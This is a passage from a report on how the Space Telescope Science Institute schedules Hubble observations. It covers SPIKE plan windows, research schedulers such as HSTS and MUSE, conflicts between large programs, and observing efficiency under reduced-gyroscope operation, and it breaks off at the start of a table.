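STScI's first solution was to plan more observations for each week than the week could hold. If one unit dropped out, the weekly scheduler could use another from the same list.

Miller reports that STScI had to overfill the long-range plan by about 100 percent, rather than the 20 percent in the original design, to get well-filled weekly schedules. The plan for a 100-hour week therefore contained 200 hours of observations.

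If the oversubscription is f, written as a fraction, and the weekly scheduler fills the week completely, the share of planned time left over is

share left over = f / (1 + f)

At 20 percent, this is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17 percent of the planned time. At 100 percent, even a perfect weekly schedule would leave out half of the time planned for that week.

STScI didn't need twice as many observing programs to plan this way, because the same unit could appear in the plan several weeks in a row. For example, 100 of the 200 hours in one week could be leftovers from the week before. But planners had to reschedule those leftovers every week, and Miller says nobody could reliably predict when an observation would happen.

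According to Giuliano, when SPIKE filled each week to capacity or below, the weekly schedule was inefficient because it lacked the right mixture of observations, but when SPIKE oversubscribed the week, the schedule was efficient and the long-range plan was unstable. In *Observing with HST III*, a conference abstract from December 1994, STScI staff called the single-week strategy "unacceptably unstable" because large numbers of observations missed their planned time.

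The instability affected astronomers as well as planners. An astronomer who also wanted to observe a target with a ground-based telescope needed to know roughly when Hubble would observe it. Research groups also had to plan when people would be available to analyze the data.

Some of the difficulty may have come from SPSS. Muscettola and Smith argue that SPSS couldn't use much of the flexibility that astronomers had allowed in their programs. If so, a better weekly scheduler could have filled a week from a shorter list, though Muscettola and Smith don't estimate how much shorter.

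### From single weeks to plan windows

A plan window is a selected part of a unit's constraint window, which is the full set of times when the observation is possible. It gives the weekly scheduler a choice without putting too many observations into the long-range plan. For example, if the Sun, the guide stars and the astronomer's requirements allow an observation at any time from February to June, SPIKE might select eight weeks in March and April as its plan window. A plan window can also consist of separate pieces with gaps between them.

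Giuliano calls the window a "best effort commitment": STScI intends to make the observation during those weeks but doesn't guarantee it. Windows for different units can overlap, and the weekly scheduler picks from all the units whose windows are open. In Giuliano's example of six observations over eight weeks, four have windows open in week 4, and the weekly scheduler can choose any of those four that haven't already run.

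An invented example shows how much choice this creates. Suppose Hubble can observe for 100 hours a week, and each week, four-week windows open for another 100 hours of observations. Hubble carries out a quarter of each group in each week of its window. At the start of any week, the weekly scheduler then has these observations available:

| Group | Hours not yet observed |
|---|---|
| Windows opening this week | 100 |
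| Windows opened one week ago | 75 |
| Windows opened two weeks ago | 50 |
| Windows opened three weeks ago | 25 |
| Total | 250 |

The weekly scheduler has 250 hours of observations to choose from when filling 100 hours, even though the long-range plan contains no more observing time than the telescope can provide. Miller calls this implicit oversubscription. If the windows were eight weeks long and observations were still scheduled at an even pace across them, the scheduler would have 450 hours to choose from.

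The last 25 hours of observations in the table have to run this week or miss their windows. The weekly scheduler therefore can't always choose the most convenient observations, because the inconvenient ones would all reach their last week together.

Longer windows give the weekly scheduler more choice, but leave the astronomer less certain of the observation date. In late 1994, STScI was assigning a single eight-week window to most observations. It was also preparing to publish the long-range plan on the World Wide Web so that astronomers could look up their windows. Some observations need much shorter windows, for example when a star must be observed at a particular point in its orbit around another star.

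SPIKE selects windows partly to balance the demand for observing time over the year and partly to spread out observations that can "hide" the South Atlantic Anomaly. The targets of these observations are behind the Earth anyway while Hubble crosses the region, so little or no observing time is lost to the crossing. It therefore helps to have some of them in every week.

For an individual observation, SPIKE favors weeks when the target is visible for longer in each orbit, there is little stray light, and Hubble can stay close to its normal roll angle. It also favors times when the target is in the continuous viewing zone, where the Earth never blocks the view during an orbit. It favors long windows too, which can conflict with the other aims. If a target has four excellent weeks followed by four with more stray light, SPIKE can choose a short, high-quality window or a longer one that includes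 the worse weeks. Giuliano says users define the criteria for the best window, but he doesn't give the weights STScI used.

### How SPIKE updates the plan each night

SPIKE's nightly run has to include the day's changes to observing programs. If SPIKE searched for the best plan from scratch each time, a small change to one program could move hundreds of unrelated observations. Giuliano's method avoids this by using the previous plan as one of the inputs:

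new plan = F(observing programs, search criteria, previous plan)

SPIKE first separates the units that already have plan windows from those that don't. It generally copies the existing windows into the new plan, then assigns windows to the remaining units in two steps.

1. A greedy search finds the best window for each unit by itself, according to the criteria that users have set.
2. A stochastic search, which makes some of its choices at random, adjusts the windows to even out the use of observing time and other resources.

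Suppose ten new units all have their best windows in March. The greedy step would put all ten there, and March might then have more observations scheduled than Hubble has time for. The second step could move some of them to April, which has more room but slightly worse windows for them. Giuliano doesn't explain how the stochastic search selects its moves or when it stops.

This method favors units that enter the plan early. A program that arrives in October has to fit around the windows SPIKE assigned in September, even if a different arrangement would be better for both. STScI accepts a less than ideal plan so that astronomers can rely on it.

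SPIKE changes an existing window in two situations. One is when Hubble has made the first of a set of linked observations. Suppose B must follow A by 10 to 20 days, and A has a plan window from March 1 to March 28. Before A runs, B could fall anywhere between March 11 and April 17. If Hubble observes A on March 5, that night SPIKE changes B's window to March 15–25, and no planner has to work out the new dates.

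The other is when a unit's constraint window changes, perhaps because the astronomer has requested a different roll angle. SPIKE then calculates how much of the plan window is still possible:

share still possible = time in both the plan window and the new constraint window / length of the plan window

If this share is above a set threshold, SPIKE keeps the part that is still possible and removes the rest. If it is below the threshold, SPIKE either replans the unit from scratch or leaves it without a window and marks it with a status flag, depending on the user's setting.

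For example, if a unit has an eight-week window and the threshold is 50 percent, a change that rules out two weeks leaves 75 percent of the window, so SPIKE shortens it to six weeks. A change that rules out six weeks leaves only 25 percent, so SPIKE either finds a new window or flags the unit. The 50 percent threshold is illustrative, since Giuliano doesn't give the value STScI used.

The threshold keeps minor changes from disrupting the plan, but several minor changes can add up. As Giuliano describes the calculation, SPIKE compares the new constraint window with the current plan window, which may already be shorter than the original. An eight-week window could shrink to six weeks, then four, then three. Each step leaves at least two-thirds of the previous window, so none would trigger replanning at a threshold of 50 percent, but the weekly scheduler would have much less choice than under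 the original plan.

SPIKE also sometimes can't process a unit, either because loading it causes an error or a crash or because some of the files it needs aren't ready. SPIKE then copies any existing plan window into the new plan and marks the unit's status field so that someone can investigate. This lets the nightly run continue and keeps the unit from disappearing from the plan.

The software flags the error, but a person has to diagnose it, and until then the old window may be wrong. For example, if an astronomer changed a unit's timing and the new version caused the error, the plan would still show the old version's dates. The flag is the only warning, so the method depends on staff checking flagged units before their windows open. Giuliano doesn't report how many flags a typical night produced or how quickly staff dealt with them.

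### How many observations ran in their windows

Miller reported in 1994 that over 95 percent of observations ran within their plan windows, even when the windows were as short as four weeks. He attributed this figure to "initial studies" but gave no details, so it isn't clear how many observations they included or whether Hubble had made them. STScI was still introducing plan windows at the end of that year, so the figure can't be based on long experience with the finished system.

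A four-week window is also easier to meet than a single week. In a simplified version of the old scheme, each week is oversubscribed by 100 percent, the weekly scheduler picks half the units at random, and the leftovers always move to the following week. Half the units run in their first week, and half of the remainder run in each later week. After four weeks,

1 − (1/2)⁴ = 0.9375

or about 94 percent have run. Real leftovers often couldn't move to the very next week, because the target might have moved too close to the Sun or a linked observation might prevent it. Still, the calculation suggests that a good part of the improvement came from giving astronomers a range of dates that STScI could keep to. Under the old scheme, planners also had to reschedule every leftover. With plan windows, a unit that doesn't run in one week stays available for the next, and nobody has to change the plan.

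Later accounts from STScI support the claim that the long-range plan was stable, but they give no figures. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2002 that principal investigators could use the plan because it was stable. STScI still uses plan windows and warns observers that the windows can change.

### The alternatives Giuliano considered

Giuliano compares plan windows with three other ways to organize the work. One is to build each weekly schedule when it is needed, with no long-range plan. Program changes would then do little harm because little would be planned in advance. But astronomers would get no advance notice of their observations. The weekly scheduler might also use up all the easy observations early in the year and leave difficult ones that don't fit together.

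STScI could instead schedule the whole cycle in detail at the start. In principle, every astronomer would know exactly when to expect data. Giuliano calls such a schedule brittle, because a change to one observation would require staff to reschedule the whole cycle. There would also be far too many possible arrangements to search for a good one. Hubble's exact position is unknown more than a few months ahead, so some of the times would be wrong even if no astronomer changed anything.

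The third alternative is the old system of separate weeks, which Giuliano thinks could work only if the long-range software included enough of the weekly scheduler's constraints to give each week the right mix of observations. STScI had considered making the long-range software more detailed. In late 1991, Johnston planned to study whether detailed scheduling within SPIKE could improve the lists that went to SPSS, and by 1994 the developers had built a prototype of a detailed Hubble scheduler. But Johnston had no plans to replace SPSS with SPIKE, because connecting SPIKE to the software that generated Hubble's commands would have been extremely expensive.

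Giuliano's evidence against the old system comes from four cycles of use, but he argues against the other two from how he expects they would behave and reports no tests of them. He also worked on SPIKE. The argument about advance notice is hard to dispute, however, because STScI required a plan that gave astronomers approximate times for their observations.

### A different approach: HSTS

Muscettola and Smith tried to improve the weekly schedule itself. They designed their Heuristic Scheduling Testbed System (HSTS) for the work that weekly schedulers did with SPSS, and they assumed that SPIKE would continue to supply each week's observations.

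HSTS combines scheduling and planning, which artificial intelligence researchers had usually treated separately. Scheduling means deciding when each observation uses the telescope. Planning, in that field, means working out the actions that make the observation possible, such as turning the telescope and warming up a camera. On Hubble, the two tasks depend on each other because the time needed to prepare for an observation depends on what the telescope was doing before it.

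HSTS represents Hubble as a set of components whose states change. For each state, it stores the conditions that the other components must meet. For example, before the Wide Field Camera can take a picture, the telescope must be locked onto the target, the camera's support module must be fully operational, and a second detector that shares the module must be off. The telescope can lock onto the target only while the Earth isn't blocking it. HSTS adds the actions that bring about each condition, then checks whether those actions have conditions of their own.

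The software works at two levels of detail. A simple model treats the whole telescope as one unit that is observing, preparing for an observation or idle. The software uses this model and an estimate of the preparation time to select the next observation. It then works out all the supporting actions in the detailed model and updates the simple model with the more accurate times before selecting another observation. SPIKE and SPSS also exchanged information, but only after planners had assigned a whole week's observations.

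HSTS also stores the order of activities and the permitted gaps between them, rather than fixing exact times too early, so start times can shift within those limits. If one activity takes slightly longer than expected, the software may be able to move the later ones without building a new schedule.

Muscettola and Smith's *Constraint-Based Integration of Planning and Scheduling for Space-Based Observatory Management* reports tests with three increasingly complete models of Hubble. Each test used 50 observing programs with one observation apiece and no time constraints from the astronomers.

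| Parts of Hubble in the model | Processor time per observation | Total running time | Period scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing and one camera | 11.6 seconds | 1 hour 9 minutes | 41.6 hours |
| The same, plus a spectrograph | 12.3 seconds | 1 hour 13 minutes | 54.4 hours |
| The same, plus data storage and communication | 21.7 seconds | 2 hours 34 minutes | 52.7 hours |

The largest model took longer mainly because it had more conditions to satisfy. The processor time per condition rose only from 0.29 seconds in the smallest model to 0.33 in the largest. If running time grows in proportion to the period scheduled, the largest model would take a little over eight hours to schedule a full week. That would be fast enough for STScI, which now starts work on a weekly schedule three weeks ahead. Muscettola (1993), in *HSTS*, likewise concluded that the system could build Hubble schedules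 quickly enough for operations.

The tests left out much of what made the real problem difficult. According to Muscettola and Smith's 1996 report, the model included only two of Hubble's six instruments and didn't account for the available electrical power. The test programs also lacked the linked observations and fixed dates that caused many of STScI's problems.

*Balancing Antagonistic Time and Resource Utilization Constraints in Oversubscribed Scheduling Problems* (Smith and Pathak, 1992) describes a separate experiment that did include time constraints. It studied a conflict similar to the one between filling each week and keeping the long-range plan reliable. A scheduler that tries to keep the telescope busy may miss observations that are possible only at certain times, but placing those observations first may leave awkward gaps between them.

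They compared two simple rules on daily schedules. One always chose the observation with the shortest expected wait. The other chose the one with the tightest time limits. They then tested a program that switched between the rules. It used the time-limit rule when some of the remaining observations had far fewer possible start times than others, and the shortest-wait rule when all of them had about the same flexibility. Muscettola and Smith give the results:

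| Rule | Time-constrained observations scheduled | Share of time the telescope was in use |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest wait first | 72% | 21.59% |
| Tightest time limits first | 93% | 17.20% |
| Switching between the two | 93% | 20.54% |

The combined method scheduled as many time-constrained observations as the time-limit rule and recovered about three-quarters of the telescope time that this rule had lost. Muscettola and Smith say the time-limit rule was quite close to the method STScI used in operations, which suggests that STScI could have gained observing time by switching methods. But STScI's weekly schedulers also placed observations by hand, and they may already have been filling some of the gaps that the rule left in the experiment. The researchers presented the combined method as a demonstration and noted that it ignored the programs' priorities.

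HSTS, a more flexible weekly scheduler, could have reduced one cause of the differences between the weekly schedule and the long-range plan by fitting in some observations that SPSS had to return. It could have done much less about program changes, which Miller considered more important, because an astronomer might withdraw or redesign an observation before anyone started work on that week's schedule. Muscettola and Smith later adapted HSTS for the Submillimeter Wave Astronomy Satellite, a smaller observatory that had to divide its viewing time among a ranked list of targets.

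## Which conflicts did planners have to settle themselves?

When two equally ranked programs need the same dates, planners have to persuade an astronomer to change one of them or ask someone with more authority which matters more. A better weekly scheduler can fit more observations into a week, but it can't resolve these conflicts. Planners had to settle them on an unusual scale in 2003, during Hubble's twelfth observing cycle.

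### Large programs in Cycle 12

Astronomers had urged STScI to devote 10 to 30 percent of Hubble's observing program to large projects of at least 100 orbits each, but it didn't fully reach that goal in the first ten cycles. In Cycle 11, STScI introduced a separate category for large proposals, and large programs received nearly 40 percent of the time available to general observers.

*Resolving inherent planning and scheduling conflicts in HST's cycle 12* (Taylor, Jordan and colleagues, 2004) reports that the new policy caused relatively little trouble in its first year. Difficulties arose in Cycle 12, when STScI accepted several large programs whose targets were identical or close together.

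*The Hubble Ultra Deep Field* (Beckwith, Somerville and Stiavelli, 2003) announced that Hubble would spend 412 orbits of 95 minutes each, or about 27 days, on a single field near the start of Cycle 12. The field lay inside another survey, GOODS, and *Deep NICMOS Images of the UDF* (Thompson, Illingworth and colleagues, 2003) was a Cycle 12 program to observe it with a different camera. These programs show how much time astronomers wanted on one small piece of sky, but they weren't necessarily the ones that staff had to change.

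Programs on the same patch of sky are harder to fit together than scattered ones. The Sun rules out their targets on the same dates, and a particular roll angle is available to all of them in the same weeks. SPIKE usually relieved an overfull month by moving some plan windows to a less crowded month, which didn't work if all the observations had the same few possible weeks.

In an invented example, three programs each need 150 orbits on the same area of sky, at a roll angle available for only five weeks. If Hubble can give 80 orbits a week to science, those weeks provide 400 orbits, but the programs need 450. Each program would fit in less than two weeks on its own, but all three won't fit even if nothing else is scheduled.

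SPIKE's long-range planner wouldn't necessarily reject such a plan. It spreads each observation's use of resources across the whole plan window and treats resource limits as preferences, according to *A Generalized Timeline Representation, Services, and Interface for Automating Space Mission Operations* (Chien, Johnston and colleagues, 2012). In the example, the three programs would add an average of 90 orbits to each week. The plan would get a poor rating but wouldn't break any strict constraint. SPIKE's scheduler for exact times, by contrast, treats an exceeded resource limit like any other violation. The version of SPIKE that STScI used in Cycle 12 may have differed from the one described in 2012.

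A planner could relieve the overload by dropping the roll requirement, cutting orbits or spreading a program over two years. The least harmful option depended on the science, so the observers had to be part of the decision. A survey that looks for changes may need all its visits in one season, while one that adds up faint light might be able to wait a year for the second half.

Taylor and colleagues write that before Cycle 12, staff had not found it difficult to fit individual programs into the overall plan. In that cycle, planners had to compromise between programs on a larger scale than ever before and quickly change their tools and techniques. They also relied more on communication within STScI and with the affected observers. They reached a workable plan only after making large and small changes to major programs.

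### What changed for Cycle 13

STScI tried to move some of this work to the proposal stage. In *New and Important Features of Cycle 13*, it warned astronomers that some Large and Treasury programs had made it substantially harder to develop an efficient long-range schedule. (Treasury programs are large programs intended to produce data that many astronomers can use.) Astronomers proposing such programs now had to describe the scheduling aspects in more technical detail. They had previously supplied much of this information only after acceptance, but APT now handled both stages, which made the information easier to collect early.

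The extra detail could show that a program's own constraints were unrealistic, but proposers still couldn't know which other programs the committee would accept. Somebody at STScI therefore still had to compare the demands of different programs.

The crowding has continued. In 2025, Reid published a map of Cycle 33 targets that shows strong concentrations around deep fields far from the plane of the Milky Way. Overlaps like these make it impossible to carry out every observation in the same calendar year, while at other times of year there may be too few targets. He tells astronomers to expect delays of a year or more for some programs, especially those with tight constraints. STScI generally doesn't let astronomers add constraints after a program is accepted, unless they couldn't have foreseen the need when they proposed it.

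### Who decides which observation goes first?

Hubble's Long Range Planning group had three members in 2019, according to one of them, Adler, in *Science Planning and Scheduling in the Multi-Mission Era*. Most observations needed no particular date or telescope orientation, so the group could place them almost anywhere in the cycle. The difficult ones had to coincide with an event, such as a planet crossing in front of its star or the Juno spacecraft passing close to Jupiter. Adler writes that these highly constrained observations had taken up a growing share of Hubble's time in recent years.

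The planners schedule time-critical observations to avoid conflicts, and consult the Hubble Mission Office about priorities when necessary. Adler doesn't say how often this happens or how the office chooses. Many conflicts probably don't require a decision about priority. If a planet crosses its star every four days, a planner may be able to use a later crossing and leave the original date for an observation of Jupiter. If neither event will happen again, somebody has to decide which observation is worth more.

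Other conflicts have to be settled with the astronomers. *Combined HST and JWST Operations* (Taylor, Abney and colleagues, 2020) describes how program coordinators work with long-range planners and weekly schedulers to resolve conflicts between programs, and consult the investigators when a program has to change. The coordinators also check that each program contains only the targets, instrument settings, constraints and observing time that STScI approved, so an astronomer can't gain an advantage over other programs by adding an unapproved fixed date.

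Planners also influence the weekly schedule by ranking the observations they pass on. In STScI's *Designing and Scheduling Telescope Observations*, the planner Brigette Hesman explains that her team gives the weekly schedulers a prioritized list of candidate observations. The team flags visits that must run in a certain period, are exceptionally long or will produce a lot of data. It spends much of its time resolving conflicts in advance so that the weekly schedulers need fewer attempts to build a schedule. Ryan Logue, one of those schedulers, compares his job to a giant puzzle that has no solution and has some pieces tied together with string.

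The weekly schedulers favor observations whose plan windows are about to close, particularly those left over from an earlier cycle. They can also bring observations forward to fill a gap.

Astronomers often ask to observe earlier when they learn that their plan windows are late in the cycle. Reid says that STScI considers these requests only if there is a compelling scientific reason, because moving one program forward displaces others and makes the schedule less efficient. The same rule applies to requests for a postponement. An observation can still move forward if that helps fill the telescope's time.

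### Targets of opportunity

A target of opportunity is an event that astronomers can anticipate but not date, such as a supernova. They can propose to observe the next suitable one, and the program waits until an astronomer triggers it. How much this disrupts other observations depends on how soon Hubble has to respond, as Reid explains:

| Time available | What STScI has to do |
|---|---|
| A few weeks or more | Add the observation through the normal process |
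| Less than two to three weeks | Change the schedule under preparation or the one Hubble is already following |
| Less than a week | Usually interrupt Hubble's observations and send it new commands |
| Less than two days | Do the same with a program that is almost ready to fly, if relay-satellite contacts come at the right times |

In 2025, STScI had Hubble observing AT2025ulz just under 24 hours after astronomers triggered the request. AT2025ulz was a possible kilonova, an explosion that can follow the collision of two neutron stars. The fastest responses Johnston reported in the early 1990s took a few days.

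Staff build the replacement schedule to protect other time-critical programs and keep the telescope busy. This can take around-the-clock work by schedulers and instrument teams, so STScI limits how many such interruptions it accepts. Putting a failed observation back into the current or next week's schedule takes the same effort, so most repeats have to wait. The AT2025ulz case is good evidence of how fast staff can rebuild a schedule, but Reid doesn't say which observations were displaced, so it isn't good evidence of how staff weigh one program against another.

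Astronomers can also request time after a discovery, from a reserve that STScI's director controls. Outside reviewers have to assess the request, which usually adds at least five days. Reid therefore recommends that astronomers apply in advance if they expect an event that needs a quick response. The annual committee then judges the observation's scientific value months before the event, and staff only have to decide how to fit it in.

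Adler writes that if a technical problem stops Hubble from working, the long-range planning group decides which observations should come first and helps get the telescope running again.

### How large is the plan, and does SPIKE still build it?

Adler describes a plan of 2,000 to 2,500 Hubble visits over about 18 months, most lasting one to five orbits. In a 2025 article, Reid mentions about 10,000 observations per cycle. Hubble completes about 5,500 orbits a year, so it couldn't make 10,000 visits of an orbit or more, and the larger figure doesn't mean that its workload had quadrupled.

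Reid discusses Hubble and Webb together and gives no separate totals, but Webb may not account for the whole difference. Giuliano and Johnston (2008), in *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for Scheduling the James Webb Space Telescope*, used a simulated program of 2,907 Webb observations, enough for 1.2 years. At that rate, Webb would make about 2,400 observations a year. Together with 2,500 Hubble visits, that makes 4,900, about half of Reid's figure. Webb's real observations may be shorter than the simulated ones, or Reid may be counting smaller units than visits. His article doesn't explain the difference, so Adler's range is the better guide to the size of Hubble's plan.

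It is also uncertain whether SPIKE still builds that plan. Chien and colleagues wrote in 2012 that STScI was using it for Hubble's long-range planning and had reworked it for Webb. Among STScI's later descriptions of the process, Adler and Reid don't name the planning software, and the 2020 article on combined operations mentions only the "Proposal Planning Subsystem". The plan windows and the division between long-range and weekly work have stayed much the same, so SPIKE or a descendant of it is plausibly still in use, though the same procedures could also run on different software.

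### MUSE and the choice between schedules

Johnston, by then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Giuliano at STScI later developed the Multi-User Scheduling Environment to help people settle conflicts between competing aims. Each participant represents one or more objectives (Johnston and Giuliano 2009, *MUSE*). The pair first applied it to Webb, which was still years from launch.

The three objectives chosen for Webb were to leave as little time unused as possible, to avoid dropping observations that had reached their last opportunity, and to save fuel. Sunlight pushes on Webb's tennis-court-sized sunshield, and the spacecraft's reaction wheels have to absorb the resulting angular momentum. When the wheels approach their limit, Webb has to fire its thrusters, and the mission may end when the fuel runs out. The order of the observations matters because one observation can cancel some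 of the momentum that another has built up.

MUSE keeps the three objectives separate and searches for a set of schedules called the Pareto frontier. A schedule belongs to this set if no other schedule is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A conventional scheduler might instead combine the objectives into a single score, but then somebody would have to decide in advance how many dropped observations are worth a given amount of fuel.

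Here is an invented choice between four schedules, where lower numbers are better:

| Schedule | Unused hours | Momentum (newton-meter-seconds) | Dropped observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| B | 14 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 16 | 13 | 4 |
| D | 12 | 18 | 1 |

Schedule C is worse than B in every column, so nobody has a reason to choose it. The other three are on the frontier. If the engineers set a limit of 18 units of momentum, they can accept B or D. If the science staff allow at most two dropped observations, they can accept only D, so both groups can agree on it. But if the science staff care mainly about unused time and set a limit of 11 hours, they will accept only A, which the engineers reject.

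Giuliano and Johnston (2010), in *Visualization Tools for Multi-Objective Scheduling Algorithms*, demonstrated a MUSE interface for this kind of discussion. Each group could enter its limits and see which schedules were acceptable to both groups, one or neither. Participants could log in at different times. If they couldn't agree, an administrative user could make the final choice or override their preferences.

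SPIKE built the schedules that MUSE compared. In the 2008 tests, a separate program gave each observation a number between 0 and 1. SPIKE sorted the observations by these numbers, scheduled the first 22 days' worth, removed conflicts and filled gaps. It then reported how much time was unused and how many observations it had dropped. The separate program used an evolutionary algorithm, which combined the numbers behind existing schedules to make new candidates and kept the better ones. It ran 20 generations of 20 candidates each, so SPIKE built 400 schedules.

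The researchers also searched for the best roll angle for each observation. In a preliminary test, they assigned random legal angles 100 times and kept the best result, which cut the total momentum build-up by 80 percent. In their first full design, they tried 400 sets of angles for each of the 400 schedules, or 160,000 combinations. The approach that chose observation times first and adjusted roll angles afterward evaluated the fewest candidates and produced the best results.

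In a follow-up, *Evaluating Multi-Objective Evolutionary Scheduling Strategies for the James Webb Space Telescope*, Giuliano and Johnston also accounted for the time Webb needs to turn between targets and for groups of observations that must share a roll angle. The same two-step approach still worked best. However, the method could keep a useless schedule because it was extreme in one respect, such as an almost empty schedule that would build up very little momentum. Giuliano and Johnston therefore set minimum standards, which steered the search toward schedules that people might use.

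These experiments compared search methods on simulated observations, so they don't show whether people make better decisions with MUSE. MUSE would also be harder to use in a dispute like the one in Cycle 12 if every large program had its own objective. Comparing every pair of objectives takes three graphs for three objectives and 45 for ten. Giuliano and Johnston's interface could instead draw each schedule as a single line across all the objectives, though they acknowledged that the lines become unreadable with many schedules.

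In 2009, the interface was a prototype, and Johnston and Giuliano said their versions for Webb and the Cassini mission to Saturn were "by no means complete". For Cassini, they modeled the choice between collecting more data and spending time sending it to Earth. They let users work on schedules that would overfill the onboard recorder, so the users could see by how much. In *Multi-Objective Scheduling for Space Science Missions* (2011), they added Cluster, four spacecraft that study plasma, and still called these applications initial.

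MUSE went beyond the prototype stage on the Cluster mission. Chien and colleagues, including both of MUSE's developers, reported in 2012 that operators had used it to balance the mission's scientific objectives. They also wrote that developers had built some of its features into SPIKE's core and were connecting them to the long-range planning systems for Hubble and Webb. STScI's later accounts of Hubble planning don't mention MUSE, so it isn't clear whether Hubble's planners ever used it to choose a schedule.

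## Did the software or the planners raise Hubble's observing efficiency?

Johnston and Giuliano built MUSE to help people choose between schedules, and they measured unused telescope time, among other things. For Hubble, STScI usually reports the opposite, observing efficiency. Efficiency has been far above the pre-launch forecast since the 1990s, and STScI staff have credited both the planning system and the people who run it.

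### What the figures measure

STScI's *HST Primer* defines observing efficiency as the fraction of total time that Hubble spends acquiring guide stars, acquiring targets and making exposures. Turning the telescope and waiting while the Earth blocks the view don't count as observing. The total includes every hour of the week, so an efficiency of 50 percent means 84 hours of observing a week. Earth blockages alone limit efficiency to about 60 percent in normal operation, according to Watkins and Roman-Duval (2026), in *Fall 2025 Meeting of Hubble Space Telescope Users Committee (STUC)*.

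The definition counts guide-star acquisition as useful time, so it does not reflect some real improvements. Jackson's group allowed 12 minutes for finding guide stars in 1988, and the typical time is now six. If a target is visible for 52 minutes of a 95-minute orbit, and we ignore other overheads, the faster acquisition increases the exposure time from 40 minutes to 46. The astronomer gets 15 percent more light, but the efficiency is 55 percent in both cases.

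STScI also counts the orbits it schedules each week. Hubble completes about 106 orbits in a week, so a schedule that uses 84 of them uses 79 percent. This percentage is higher than the observing efficiency because each scheduled orbit counts in full, even if the target is hidden for 40 minutes of it.

### From 35 percent to over 50

Giuliano wrote in 1998 that Hubble had sustained efficiencies of over 50 percent, compared with a maximum of 35 percent in pre-launch estimates. *Impact of observing constraints and unplanned events on observatory efficiency* (Workman, Kinzel and colleagues, 2000) reported that weekly schedules were consistently over 50 percent efficient, compared with an original goal of less than 35 percent. The difference of 15 percentage points equals about 25 hours of observing a week.

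The 35 percent was a forecast, so some of the apparent rise may only mean that the forecast was too low. To tell how much the planning process improved, we would need measured efficiencies from before and after STScI changed it. Giuliano gives no measured efficiencies for the first four observing cycles, which came before plan windows.

He writes that dividing the work between a long-range plan and a weekly schedule "helped" Hubble reach these efficiencies. But STScI already divided the work this way before it introduced plan windows, and he says that oversubscribed weeks were already producing efficient schedules. Plan windows may therefore have improved the stability of the long-range plan without raising efficiency above what STScI could already reach.

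Workman and colleagues credit more than 14 years of experience and analysis by the staff responsible for Hubble's ground systems, flight operations, instruments and user support. This is compatible with Giuliano's explanation, since experienced staff decided how to use the software and what to change in it. Giuliano, who worked on SPIKE, emphasized its architecture, while Workman's team, which included long-range planners, emphasized operational experience, so each credited work close to their own.

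Efficiencies of over 60 percent came from special efforts to use continuous viewing opportunities and from campaigns such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long observation of one small patch of sky in 1995. The usual limit doesn't apply to targets in the continuous viewing zone, but a scheduler can use such a target only if an astronomer has requested it. The choice of science programs therefore affects efficiency before SPIKE or the planners begin scheduling.

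Workman's team also thought efficiency could have been even higher. They distinguished known limits of the spacecraft, which planners could allow for in advance, from unplanned events such as equipment trouble and urgent new observations. Both reduced observing time, but the known limits hardly disturbed the long-range plan, while the unplanned events disrupted it.

### The change planners made in 2009

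Adler attributes one gain to the long-range planners, who changed their process in 2009 to make better use of observations that could be scheduled through the South Atlantic Anomaly. The change allowed Hubble to complete three or four more science orbits a week, or up to 200 a year. STScI had maintained the gain when he wrote about it ten years later.

At roughly 80 orbits a week, the change increased Hubble's output by 4 to 5 percent. Adler presents it as the planners' initiative, and it is the best documented case of people at STScI raising efficiency by changing how they planned. He doesn't explain whether they changed SPIKE's criteria, selected observations by hand or did both. If they changed the criteria, the software then applied their idea to the whole pool every night, and it would make little sense to credit only the planners or only the software.

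The timing also makes the gain hard to check. The planners made the change right after the last Hubble servicing mission, in which astronauts installed two new instruments and replaced all six gyroscopes. The new instruments or the gyroscopes could have affected how many orbits fit into a week. Adler attributes the gain of three or four orbits to the planning change but doesn't describe how his group separated its effect from those of the new hardware.

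### Scheduling with two gyroscopes

Hubble normally uses three gyroscopes to measure how it is turning. When some fail or NASA switches one off to preserve it, the rules for pointing the telescope change while much of the observing program stays the same, so gyroscope losses are a useful test of how well the planning process adapts.

NASA switched Hubble to two gyroscopes in August 2005, using magnetic sensors, star trackers and a fine guidance sensor in place of the third. Image quality was practically unchanged, but planners had much less freedom in scheduling. *HST Two-Gyro Handbook* (Sembach 2006) explains that only about half the sky was available at a time, compared with over 80 percent before. The avoidance zone around the Sun grew from 50 degrees to 60, and a large region ahead of the Sun was also closed. Some targets could be observed on fewer than half as many days a year. Bruce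 Margon, STScI's associate director for science, said in *Hubble Now on Two Gyroscope Mode* that the change made scheduling "considerably more complex".

NASA's Hubble team had at first expected to get about 70 percent of the science possible with three gyroscopes, as Spaceflight Now reported in 2006. STScI's schedulers made a more detailed forecast by building a trial long-range plan. They took the observations accepted for Cycle 13, changed constraints that were incompatible with two gyroscopes, and scheduled the result. STScI's *HST Two-Gyro Handbook Update for Cycle 14 Phase II Proposals* gives their estimate as about 71 to 73 prime orbits a week, compared with about 80 on three gyroscopes. (Prime orbits are those used for the main observations, as opposed to the snapshots that fill gaps.)

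The forecast helped show what NASA would gain by switching early. Hubble would lose about eight orbits a week at first, but STScI expected about 2,000 more orbits over the life of the gyroscopes.

In the first full cycle on two gyroscopes, STScI scheduled about 71 to 73 prime orbits a week, exactly as predicted. This is good evidence that planners could work out the effect of new constraints before those constraints took effect. It is weaker evidence of whether the planners or the software did the difficult part, because both the trial plan and the real schedules depended on planners and software together.

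The efficiency also fell by about a tenth, from around 50 percent to less than 45, according to STScI's *HST Observing Efficiency*. Preston Burch, NASA's Hubble program manager, described the loss as only "a few percent", which fits if he meant percentage points. Packing the main observations more tightly helped maintain the number of prime orbits but left fewer gaps for snapshots. Sembach reports that STScI completed fewer snapshots and introduced a new category of survey proposals in response.

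### Scheduling with one gyroscope

By 2024, only three of the gyroscopes installed in 2009 still worked, and one of those was giving trouble. In June, NASA began operating Hubble with one gyroscope and kept another in reserve. Hubble then took longer to turn to a target and lock onto it. SpaceNews reported that Patrick Crouse, the Hubble project manager, expected the schedule to fall from 85 orbits a week to 74, a reduction he put at 12 percent.

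*Meeting of Hubble's Space Telescope Users Committee (STUC)* (Teplitz 2025) gives an early result from a December 2024 meeting. *Hubble Space Telescope Status* (Carlberg 2026), presented to the committee that selects Hubble's programs, gives a later result, and STScI's *HST Overview and Status* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure.

| Source | Orbits a week on one gyroscope | Comparison with three gyroscopes |
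|---|---|---|
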